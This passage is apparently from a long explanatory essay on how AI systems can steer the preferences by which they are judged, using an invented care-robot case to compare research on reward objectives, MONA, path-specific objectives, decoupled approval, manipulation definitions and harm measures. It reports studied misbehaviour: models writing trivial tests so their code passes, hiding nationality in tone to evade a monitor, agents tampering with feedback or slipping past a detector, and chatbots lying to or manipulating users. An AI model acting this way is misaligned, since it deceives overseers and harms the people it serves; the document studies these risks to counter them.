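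A stricter version maximises real-time reward, but considers only policies that leave the person no different than doing nothing would. This constraint excludes the lectures about bruises, but also a good conversation about grief. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only policy that satisfies it.

Both versions require the designer to specify the counterfactual, which is as hard here as when defining influence. A human carer and a place in a care home would each have made the client a somewhat different woman. Neither woman would have lived through Tuesday's fall, so the designer would also have to decide how much each knows about it.

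One test that avoids the counterfactual is to change the system's objective slightly and see whether people end up with different values. Suppose one group of robots is rewarded slightly more when clients enjoy television, and another group when clients enjoy music. If the first group's clients come to want television and the second group's come to want music, the robots are probably steering them. But a robot could also make its clients agree to whatever it suggests. If this happened under both objectives, the test would find no difference between the groups.

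### When everyone has an assistant

For a single robot in a single flat, "without the system" at least describes a possible situation. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, represent a user's values as a point V, the assistant's picture of those values as M, and the values that best suit current conditions as E. Leaving out random variation and the influence of other people, the user's values change at each step by:

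w(E − V) + α(M − V)

Here w is how fast she learns from experience, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her. As an invented example, suppose V, M and E all start at 0, then conditions change and E becomes 1. If w is 0.1, α is 0.3 and the assistant never updates its picture, her values stop at 0.25, where the two pulls balance. If the assistant does update its picture, the picture follows her values and they eventually reach 1, though more slowly than they would have without the assistant.

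Tomašev and colleagues conclude that aligning assistants to a fixed picture of people's values risks lock-in for whole groups, and that adaptive assistants reduce this risk. Adaptation doesn't remove it. In their model, people use an assistant more when its picture matches their values, so a user can keep trusting it even when both the picture and the values are poorly suited to current conditions. The model shows how lock-in could happen, but it isn't evidence that lock-in does happen. It assumes that some set of values suits the conditions best, and that assistants pull people towards their past values rather than towards whatever is easiest to satisfy.

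The full model also includes the influence of other people's values, which makes the counterfactual harder to define. If the client gives up her assistant, she still talks to her daughter and neighbours, who have kept theirs. To remove the influence of assistants completely, the designer would have to imagine a society without them. People in that society would read different news and do different jobs, and nobody can observe what they would want. Using the values people held before assistants existed would avoid the guesswork, but it would hold everyone to the standards of an earlier time.

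Comparing one assistant with another is easier, but it can't detect influence that they share. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) studied people who discussed dilemmas with one of three language models. The models made no recommendations, but participants' priorities still shifted, on average, towards personal concerns in all three groups. Their favourable ratings of the conversations didn't reveal the shift. A designer who used one of these models as the baseline for another could have missed most of it. However, the paper's title describes the shift as temporary, and the dilemmas weren't the participants' own.

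Researchers who study social media have faced the same choice of baseline. Carroll and colleagues list studies that compared a platform's recommendations with posts in chronological order, random recommendations, another recommender and no platform at all. In a randomised experiment of the last kind, people gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections. According to *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), they followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. The experiment is good evidence about what happens to a person who leaves while nearly everyone else stays, but it didn't test what people would be like if Facebook had never existed.

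### If she were fully informed

The designer could look for a wiser version of the client instead of one from another time. In "Moral Realism" (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton held that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of him would want him to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead.

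The informed version of the client advises her actual self rather than replacing her. If she knew everything about her tablets, she wouldn't need the leaflet in the box, but she would still want her actual self to read it. Relying on this advice goes further than Sumner's condition that satisfaction must be informed, which only tests whether the client would still be content if she knew the facts.

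Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) extends the idealisation to character and applies it to humanity as a whole. On this view, an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. Carroll and colleagues class both this proposal and correcting people's answers for cognitive biases as privileged reward, in which the designer picks one state θ* and uses it for every term.

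Idealisation deals well with concealment, because an informed client would know about the pharmacy's letter and an informed Alice would know what her diet was doing to her. It is less clear what it implies for Derek, who might understand exactly how miserable he would be and still choose poetry. Even a well-chosen θ* can give a system a reason to move the actual person away from it, as Derek's ambition does.

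The designer also needs a way to idealise the person's answers, and Carroll and colleagues consider two. The designer could work backwards from people's actual answers, which requires a correct mathematical account of every human bias. Or the designer could put people in conditions where they would answer without bias, but the philosopher Roderick Firth thought that an ideal observer would have to be omniscient. Carroll and colleagues doubt that either way will be available in practice, or that a single "true reward function" exists.

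Facts also have to be presented in some way, and the presentation can affect people's judgement. Kanwal and Tran cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. A perfectly informed client might not be swayed by the wording. But anyone predicting what she would think has to rely on the answers of real people, who are swayed by it, and so has to choose which answer to count.

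This makes the idealising step another place where the robot could game the score. Nobody can put the Sunday question to a fully informed client, so the company would train a model to predict her answer. If that model learns from her conversations with the robot, the lectures about bruises will have affected its data, and it may predict that she wouldn't mind the bruises even if she knew everything. The company could train the model before the robot arrives and then leave it unchanged, but the client couldn't correct any mistakes in it by objecting, and a robot that optimises against it would tend to find them.

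### A veto for every version

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule of their own that doesn't require choosing among the versions. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every reachable version of the person likes it at least as much as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

EU_θ(π) is the total that a person in state θ would expect from policy π. A state is reachable if some policy the system could follow might bring it about. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. The complete rule, ParetoUD, extends Pettigrew's before-and-after test to whole policies and to every version of the person.

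Their example of the rule is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but every version of Taylor agrees that either career is better than staying stuck. The rule therefore allows the system to encourage Taylor towards either one.

Such agreement is rare, because versions of the person that don't exist yet, and that only manipulation would produce, also have a veto. The more ways a system can change someone, the more versions it has to satisfy. The ordinary Bob vetoes the conspiracy content, and Diana, when tired, vetoes the nudge to exercise, so in both cases the system is only allowed to do nothing. Doing nothing always passes because it is the baseline for judging every other policy. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings nothing else will pass, and suggest this may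 be a reason to ask whether the system should be built at all.

The rule can also permit too much if doing nothing is bad enough. If the client would otherwise lie in bed all day, every version of her may prefer rough lifting and lectures to no robot. Pareto efficiency needn't exclude them, even if gentle lifting is better by her original standard. The version who no longer minds bruises might prefer rough lifting because it is quicker, so the rule doesn't rank one above the other. In the paper's water example, the rule favors frightening the man, since every version of him would rather he drank two units than one. Carroll and colleagues mark that result as hard to assess.

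### The eight objectives compared

The paper compares eight objectives on a few small examples. The table gives the best policy under each objective for Bob, who starts in his ordinary state, and for Derek.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Often rewards influence |
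| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | No credit for improving on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
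| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Less capable, and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Someone must choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable version, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

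Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone whichever version the designer favours, because they permit almost nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight "either err towards causing undesirable AI influence, or are overly risk-averse". They think this suggests that a straightforward solution "may not exist".

That is weaker than an impossibility proof. They tested eight objectives, chose the examples and judged the results themselves, and they invite readers to disagree with their verdicts. But the difficulty arose even though they assumed that the designer knows exactly how each version of the person would judge everything and how each action would change her, which is far more than real designers know. Better data about people therefore wouldn't remove the difficulty.

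They expect designers to face a trade-off. A designer can insist on benefits that every version of the person would accept and risk building a system that does very little, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk allowing bad ones. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose judgement counts.

In his own theory of how people should choose when their values will change, Pettigrew proposes a compromise where they give their past, present and future selves different weights and follow the weighted average of those selves' values. Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant step forward but point out that it doesn't settle how to choose the weights. If people reassess the weights at every decision, even reasonable ones could lead to inconsistent plans. When an AI is making the choice, the weight on the person's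 future selves would also matter a great deal, because those are the selves the AI can change.

### Judging the change instead of choosing a judge

Kanwal and Tran reply that the unanimity rule is too conservative and that influence is "neither bad nor avoidable". They would let a system improve people's well-being, as well as it can estimate it, within limits on how it may change them. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to values. One limit concerns the conflict between those layers:

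conflict at each step, discounted and added up ≤ ε_coh

The tolerance, ε_coh, is how much conflict the designer allows. Another limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not reject the whole course of events when she looks back on it from her final state.

Alice's assistant would probably pass both tests, because it ended the conflict between her appetite and her concern for her health by soothing away the concern, and the final Alice endorses the result. Ruling it out would therefore depend on the limits on manipulation and distorted beliefs that Kanwal and Tran also want. They present their proposal as a starting point and leave many details open, including how to measure conflict between layers.

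Sharma and colleagues had a model make such judgements about real conversations. They instructed it not to count a change in someone's values as a distortion if the assistant helped the person express values they already held, or if the assistant corrected a factual mistake and the person's values changed as a natural result. These criteria concern how the change came about, so the model doesn't have to decide whether the person's earlier or later values are right.

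For Alice, the answers depend on her health. The assistant's reassurance corrected her if she had wrongly believed that one burger a week could kill her, but misled her if her doctor's warnings were accurate. She might be sincere in either case, and asking her wouldn't reveal which had happened, though a blood test might.

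## Can a system be built with no reason to influence the answer?

A designer who can't settle whose judgement should count could instead try to remove the robot's incentive to influence the answer. The client would still answer the Sunday question, and training would still use her answer, but the robot would gain nothing by changing what she notices, believes or wants. Most proposals of this kind change how the robot is trained, though a cruder one simply forbids manipulation.

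### Shorter and longer horizons

The lectures about bruises didn't lower the robot's total until the third week, so the company could try training it on one week's answer at a time. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe three effects of shortening the horizon, one of which makes the problem worse.

A short horizon rules out slow influence. If it takes ten weeks to persuade the client not to mind her bruises, a robot whose training covers one week can't finish persuading her in the time that counts. A short horizon can also leave too little time for quick influence to make up for its initial loss, as in Bob's case.

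But other kinds of influence increase reward immediately and reduce it by more later, and a system with a short horizon ignores the later loss. The paper gives the example of clickbait, where a misleading headline gets a click today but makes the user trust the recommender less tomorrow. A system that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

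The care robot could face the same choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the client enters a harm score of 4 after an honest week. If the robot tells her a comforting lie about her hip, she enters a 1, but on Monday she finds out and stops trusting it. After that, she enters a 7 for an honest week and a 6 for a week with another lie. A robot trained on one week at a time would lie every week, and its scores for the year would add up to 307, compared with 208 for a year of honesty. A robot trained on the year's total would do best to tell the truth until the last Sunday and then lie.

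Carroll and colleagues conclude that no change of horizon is guaranteed to remove every influence incentive. A one-week horizon also removes the system's reason to persuade the client to do her physiotherapy, because the first week leaves her sore and cross.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping the short horizon and getting the foresight from a person. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximises:

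r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

A physiotherapist could act as the robot's overseer. On Monday she approves of the exercises because she expects them to help by spring, and the robot gets the reward for her approval that same day. If it lectures the client about bruises instead, its reward depends on her opinion of the lecture and on the lecture's effect on this week's answer. Training gives the lecture no credit for the 1s the client enters in later weeks.

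Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval it is about to receive, for example by convincing the physiotherapist that a bad plan is good.

The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. In one task, the model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they were thorough, and for a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests so simple that a bad program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA and the same rewards at each step, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The task resembles preference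 tampering because the model helps set the standard for its own later work.

In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning rarely triggered the monitor, but it learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and expressed doubts about an English teacher with identical finances. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

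Both tasks had only two steps, and the model was much weaker than current ones. In the programming task, the researchers had to tell it to be a "bad programmer" so that training could improve its performance. They studied longer sequences only in a small grid world, where an agent could block a camera and score twice. Agents with longer horizons learned to do this, but the fully short-sighted agent didn't.

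The method also works only if the approval doesn't depend on outcomes. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers passed each rewritten application to a second, unchanging copy of the model and based the approval on whether that copy decided correctly. The model in training went back to hiding nationality in its tone, because the copy responded to that signal. A care company could easily make the same mistake. If the physiotherapist notices that lectured clients enter lower scores and starts approving of lectures for that reason, the robot again has an incentive to lecture.

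This restriction may make raters easier to flatter, because they don't see the consequences of the advice. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and others to reduce sycophancy by showing raters the simulated results of an AI's advice, but they prefer to withhold results and deal with flattery by other means. MONA itself doesn't address flattery that works in a single reply, so it wouldn't have prevented the problem with GPT-4o.

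Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a model may have picked up manipulative habits elsewhere in its training. A system rewarded only for plans its overseer understands also won't learn good plans that she doesn't understand. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, because monitoring could still catch most reward hacking. They intended MONA for systems that people can no longer monitor reliably.

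### Leaving her standard out of the calculation

Another approach keeps the long horizon and ignores one of the routes by which the robot can lower the score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. For the care robot, the main routes are:

robot's action → her arms → harm score

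robot's action → her standard → harm score

Ordinary training rewards a drop in the score whichever route produced it. A path-specific objective rewards only the part that comes through her arms. To calculate it, the designer picks a default action, ā, such as lifting her in silence, and estimates the standard Z that she would then have. The designer scores the real condition of her arms by that standard:

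path-specific score of action a = U(a, Z_ā)

The lectures leave her arms as bruised as before, and the week is still a 4 by the estimated standard, so the lectures earn no credit. If the robot learns to lift gently and her answer by the same standard would fall to 2, it gets full credit. The designer also has to ignore any change in her standard caused by the bruises themselves, because someone who has had bruises for months may stop minding them.

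The natural shifts objective is one version of this method. Designers can also freeze the client's current standard, or apply a general rule for how standards tend to change. All three versions treat her standard as "delicate state", the paper's term for something that is easy to manipulate and hard to judge as better or worse.

In a toy example, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but a man blocks the short way unless the agent knocks him into the river. An ordinary agent knocks him in. An agent with a path-specific objective gets only the reward it would get if he were still on the path, so it takes the long way. But if it acts at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocks him in by accident and then takes the short way, since he no longer blocks it.

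Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but it could be a problem with the client. Suppose the designer applies the client's current standard at each decision, and a careless remark by the robot has already made the client stop minding bruises. The robot had no reason to make the remark, but from then on it can lift her roughly with little penalty.

A system with no reason to influence people can still influence them. The researchers simulated a recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. With path-specific objectives, the recommendations stayed about as accurate and users' preferences drifted more slowly, but they still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more, because a system that predicts people's tastes well keeps showing them the same topics.

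The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people hear from several sides and can think critically. Stability is less likely for a woman who lives alone and talks mostly to one robot. Farquhar and colleagues know of no way to prove that a state is stable, though a single bad outcome can prove that it isn't.

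As with natural shifts, the designer has to estimate what the client's standard would have been. Over more than one step, experiments can't establish this without further assumptions, so in practice the designer would need a good simulation of the client. The designer can also leave out too much. If the designer treats her beliefs as delicate too, the robot has no incentive to hide the pharmacy's letter, but also none to tell her truthfully that her hip isn't broken.

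### Learning what she wants without steering the lesson

Some designs give the robot no fixed reward and let it learn the client's wishes as it works. The robot can then influence what it learns by choosing whom and when to ask, or whether to ask at all. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that would limit this influence.

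A learning process is unriggable if no policy can shift what the system will learn on average. Let h be a complete history of the system's actions and observations. The learning process ρ gives each possible reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ), and e_ρ(h) is the average of those reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any earlier point h_m, the following sum is the same for every policy π:

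Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) · e_ρ(h)

Here ξ stands for the system's initial beliefs about which environment it is in.

A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the system can discover but not alter. In symbols, there must be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment μ, such that:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

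The history appears only in the last term, as evidence about which environment the system is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

In Armstrong and colleagues' example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as the goal. Banking is easier and brings a reward of 10, while medicine brings 1. If the child knows that the parents agree but not what they think, asking either one only reveals the opinion they already share, so the process is uninfluenceable. The process is riggable if the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, because the child can then choose the career by choosing whom to ask.

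Now suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents would disagree, the choice of parent still determines the career, so the process is influenceable.

An unriggable process can still allow serious manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to earn a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its opponent wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

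Riggable processes can also make an agent avoid questions. Armstrong and colleagues set the career example on a small grid, with both parents certain to recommend medicine. Until the agent asked a parent, its reward was the average of the rewards for the two careers. It therefore never asked and went straight to the banker's money, which was worth 4.9 by its own calculation and −0.1 by the correct one. A care robot designed this way would avoid asking the client about the hoist if it expected her to object.

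Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened under some fixed policy. They compare this to telling an agent to pursue whatever goal would have been in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it gains nothing from this. On the grid, the fixed policy was to go to the mother, so the correct goal was whatever she would say. An agent with that goal took the right career in each case they tested.

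But they also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To prevent this, the designers would have to decide in advance which of the client's later changes of mind should count. If they forgot about wheelchairs, she couldn't correct the robot by telling it that she had come to like hers. An ordinary robot would accept the correction, so it could also gain by prompting one.

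### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, accept that the system will sometimes corrupt its feedback, and try to stop it from learning to do so. At each step, the system picks two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training then uses the rating to make the rated action more or less likely.

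Suppose the client's approval rating is 6 for gentle lifting and 2 for a flattering speech. Hearing the speech also puts her in a good mood, which adds 5 to her next rating, whatever it is for. In ordinary training, she rates what the robot has just done, so gentle lifting gets 6, the speech gets 7, and the robot learns to make speeches. With decoupled approval, the robot might make the speech while asking about gentle lifting, which then gets 11. But it is equally likely to make the speech whichever action it asks about, so her good mood raises both ratings by the same amount on average, and gentle lifting keeps its lead of 4.

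The proof follows the same reasoning. If δ(s, k) is the true approval of the action k that the system asks about, and c is the corruption caused by the action it takes, then:

observed rating = δ(s, k) + c

Because the system chooses the two actions independently, c has no connection with k, and its effect on the average update is zero.

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated 3D world, to test such methods. An agent collects apples, and the simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change its own feedback by pushing a block. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than a set amount.

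| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Short-sighted approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with feedback out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the short horizon and the approval. Agents rated on the action they had taken pushed blocks they came across but didn't look for them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining difference. An agent that couldn't gain from tampering still moved the blocks in 6% of episodes, probably by accident. With another learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

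The detector had recognised tampering almost perfectly in an agent that hadn't trained against it, but it failed once an agent did. That agent learned to nudge each block a little at a time, much as the chatbot in the booking experiment switched to talking users out of their trips when a filter caught its lies.

These results come from two training runs per method. The simulated supervisor's approval came from a network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards, so it reflected the long-term value of every action, which a real client doesn't know.

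The assumption that corruption raises all ratings equally is a more serious limitation. It holds if the client is in a good mood or has become generous with her scores, but not for preference tampering such as the lectures about bruises, which raise her rating of rough lifting in particular. If she now rates rough lifting 8 and gentle lifting 6, training will favour rough lifting even when the robot asks about actions it isn't taking. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption break their assumption.

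### Forbidding manipulation

A company could instead make it a rule that the robot must not manipulate its client. It would then need a definition that somebody could apply. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that existing definitions draw on four features:

- Incentive: influencing the person increases the system's reward in training.
- Intent: it makes sense to describe the system as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective.
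- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- Harm: the influence harms the person, for instance by the counterfactual account.

They don't combine these into a single definition because each causes difficulties. A system could manipulate someone by chance, without any incentive to. Making people opt out of organ donation instead of opting in exploits their inertia and greatly increases registrations. Some people see this as manipulation, but few see it as harmful.

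*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which an AI system manipulates someone if it covertly steers their beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that it hides from them. This definition doesn't require harm, so it would cover a robot that ran the daughter's secret campaign against online bingo, even if the client ended up better off.

The lectures about bruises are harder to classify. The robot argues openly, and the client knows it is trying to change her mind, but she may not know that its reward depends on her answer. If the company told her, the objective would no longer be hidden and the lectures would fall outside the narrower definition, though they might work just as well. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) makes a related objection to linking manipulation too closely with covertness, which it considers a good sign of manipulation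 on average but one that can mislead in particular cases.

Enforcing either definition is difficult. Carroll and colleagues point out that people asked whether a system influenced them covertly may be mistaken about how it works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Listing forbidden tactics may not be enough. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Sabour and colleagues gave conversational AI agents hidden objectives without telling them which tactics to use, and the agents still steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions.

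A ban that depends on harm has a further problem if the company measures harm by the Sunday answer. Let A be that answer. The ban then becomes:

influence x is forbidden if A with x > A without x

The ban forbids only influence that raises the client's answer. It allows the lectures, because she settles at a 1 with them and would enter a 4 without them. It forbids the robot from reading her the pharmacy's letter, because she would then enter a 7 instead of a 2. The more completely the lectures change her standard, the more clearly the ban allows them. The ban also adds nothing to the robot's existing incentives, because the robot already loses reward for raising her answer.

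The company could break the circle by using the standard she had before the lectures. The ban would then forbid the lectures, but it would also forbid the wheelchair trip, which would bring back lock-in. Without the harm condition, the ban would cover the hidden letter but not the open lectures. The company could instead send someone to examine her arms, but it would then need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on her answer. If it had one cheap enough to use every week, it could train the robot on that measure instead.

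## Can harm be measured without relying on what people say?

The company could count injuries, check what the client is free to do, estimate how she would have fared without the robot, or help her judge the robot better. For each measure, we can ask whether the robot could game it and whether using it would mean overruling clients who are right about their own lives.

### Bruises, falls and bank balances

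A nurse can photograph the client's arms every month without asking how she feels about them. The lectures about bruises don't change what the photographs show, and hiding the pharmacy's letter doesn't change the number of tablets in the box. These indicators would therefore be much harder for a robot to improve by talking to the client.

It may still find other ways. Once the company rewards the robot for an indicator, Goodhart's law applies to that indicator as it did to the Sunday answer:

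| Indicator | What the company wants | A cheaper way to improve the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bruises on her arms | Gentle lifting | Leave her in bed |
| Injuries in her medical record | Fewer injuries | Don't call the doctor who keeps the record |
| Blood pressure at a monthly check | The right tablets every day | The right tablets in the week before the check |
| Savings | Protection from fraud | Turn the heating down |
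| Share of her refusals that the robot respects | Respect for her decisions | Ask only about things that don't matter |

The company could add muscle strength and room temperature to the list, but the robot could then neglect whatever the longer list left out.

Broken hips are harder to fake, but they are rare. Suppose three in a hundred clients break a hip in a typical year. In over a third of years, a company with a hundred clients would see either at most one broken hip or at least five by chance alone. The company could therefore take years to notice that a new version of the software was dangerous.

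Using indicators can also mean overruling the client, for example by keeping her out of the garden to reduce an injury count. Her savings fall by £2,000 whether she gives the money to her granddaughter or a fraudster takes it. The company could ask her which losses she accepts, but then it would be relying on her answers again.

### What she is free to do

The capability approach, which Sen and Nussbaum developed, also looks at what people are able to do. One client stays indoors because she likes it there, and another because nobody will push her wheelchair. They spend their days the same way, but only the first could go out. A robot that has to keep the garden within a client's reach still lets her decide whether to go there.

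Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, turn a similar idea into an objective for AI systems. They define agency as the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to well-being. If f(g) is the value of a goal g, taking into account whether the person can achieve it, her agency at time t is the sum over her goals:

F_t = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(g_k)

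Suppose the garden is worth 4 to the client, phone calls with her sister 3 and television 1, for a total of 8. If the robot stops taking her outside but installs a much better television, the values might become 0, 3 and 6, which raises the total to 9 even though she has lost the garden.

Mitelut and colleagues foresee this problem and penalise the loss by multiplying the new value of any goal that has become less valuable by a weight, ζ. As they write the formula, however, the weight has no effect when a goal disappears completely, because the goal's new value is zero. A negative weight can also make closing the garden score higher than only reducing its value. If ζ is −2 and the garden's value falls to 2, the total is −4 + 3 + 6 = 5, whereas closing the garden gives 0 + 3 + 6 = 9. A designer could avoid this by subtracting a penalty for the size of the drop. With a penalty of 3 for each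 point lost, closing the garden would give 9 − 12 = −3.

The case for measuring options separately from satisfaction is stronger than the case for this formula. Mitelut and colleagues simulated a person who repeatedly chose among four options with the same average reward. When only random outside influences changed how she valued the options, she kept choosing all four. They then added a truthful adviser that knew how she valued the options and slightly raised the value she placed on whatever it recommended. Its influence was 1/200 as strong as the random influences, but over 10,000 steps one option came to dominate. Her total reward was also higher than without the adviser, so a measure of satisfaction would have recorded an improvement.

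The researchers chose the rules by which the simulated person changed, so the result shows that such a loss can happen, but not how often. They also found that a hard limit on how far the adviser could devalue an option preserved the person's choices, a result they call trivial.

The robot could game a count of options by giving the client 300 television channels. It could also leave the front door unlocked while telling her every day that the pavement is dangerous. Asking her whether she feels free wouldn't settle whether she is, because, as Mitelut and colleagues point out, people can feel in control without being in control. Checking what happens when clients try to use an option would be more informative. If a client asks for a human carer, the company can record whether and how soon one arrives. But this check misses clients who never ask because they have come to believe that nobody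 would replace the robot.

Someone also has to decide which options are worth keeping. Mitelut and colleagues count only goals that promote well-being, and argue that AI systems must increasingly judge the effects on people's agency because people can't foresee those effects. They suggest starting by checking an AI's proposals against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That would protect the client from a locked door, but it would offer little guidance if she wanted to sell her flat and move in with her daughter. She would give up many options, as people do when they marry or have children, but a robot that resisted the move to protect her agency would be overruling her.

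### What would have happened otherwise

The formal definition of harm by Richens and colleagues puts the counterfactual comparative account into a formula. An agent takes action a in context x, and the outcome is y. The designer compares this with a default action, ā. For a finite set of outcomes, the harm is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here y* is an outcome that might have followed the default action, and U is the user's utility. For each y*, the formula weights how much better off the user would have been by the probability of y* given what did happen. The "max" prevents outcomes in which she would have been worse off from cancelling out the harm. A matching formula measures the benefit.

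Their main example concerns a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Among 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| | Survive | Saved by treatment | Killed by treatment who would have lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 500 | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 800 | 300 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 800 | 400 | 100 |

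If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 100/1,000 = 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4, respectively. For both treatments, benefit minus harm equals the 0.3 improvement in the survival rate, so an agent that maximises survival has no reason to prefer either one. Doctors prefer treatment 1 because it kills nobody who would otherwise have lived.

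This difference doesn't appear in the survival figures, and nobody can observe the same patient with and without treatment. The designer therefore needs a causal model of how each treatment works. When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues can still calculate an upper limit on the harm.

They also prove a result about "factual" objectives, which depend only on the context, the action and the outcome. Rewards learned from human feedback can be factual in this sense. If the user cares enough about outcomes, then for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the objective needlessly harmful. After that change, a policy can be optimal under the objective even though another action would serve the user at least as well with less harm. Retraining on the same objective doesn't fix this. The theorem doesn't establish that such a change is likely. It also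 assumes a fixed utility function, so the problem it describes is different from persuasion.

Counterfactual harm can be useful when people agree on the utility. Richens and colleagues estimated that a lower dose of the drug aripiprazole could reduce expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the treatment's effect.

The client's case is harder because the robot can change her utility. Let U be the negative of her Sunday score, and let the default be gentle lifting. Before the lectures, she would give a rough week a 4 and a gentle one a 2, so a week of rough lifting causes a harm of 2. After the lectures, she might give either week a 1, and the harm is then 0. The definition requires "the user's utility" but doesn't specify whether to use her utility from before or after the lectures, so the designer still has to choose.

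The choice of default also matters, because even rough lifting may count as harmless if the default is no carer. A robot that supplies its own causal model could also game the measure by claiming that a client who fell would have fallen anyway. The company can't check that claim for a single fall, but it could compare falls across many similar clients.

### What a regulator has to show

The European Union's AI Act includes a test that doesn't depend on a victim's complaint. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an AI practice when four conditions hold together:

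- Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
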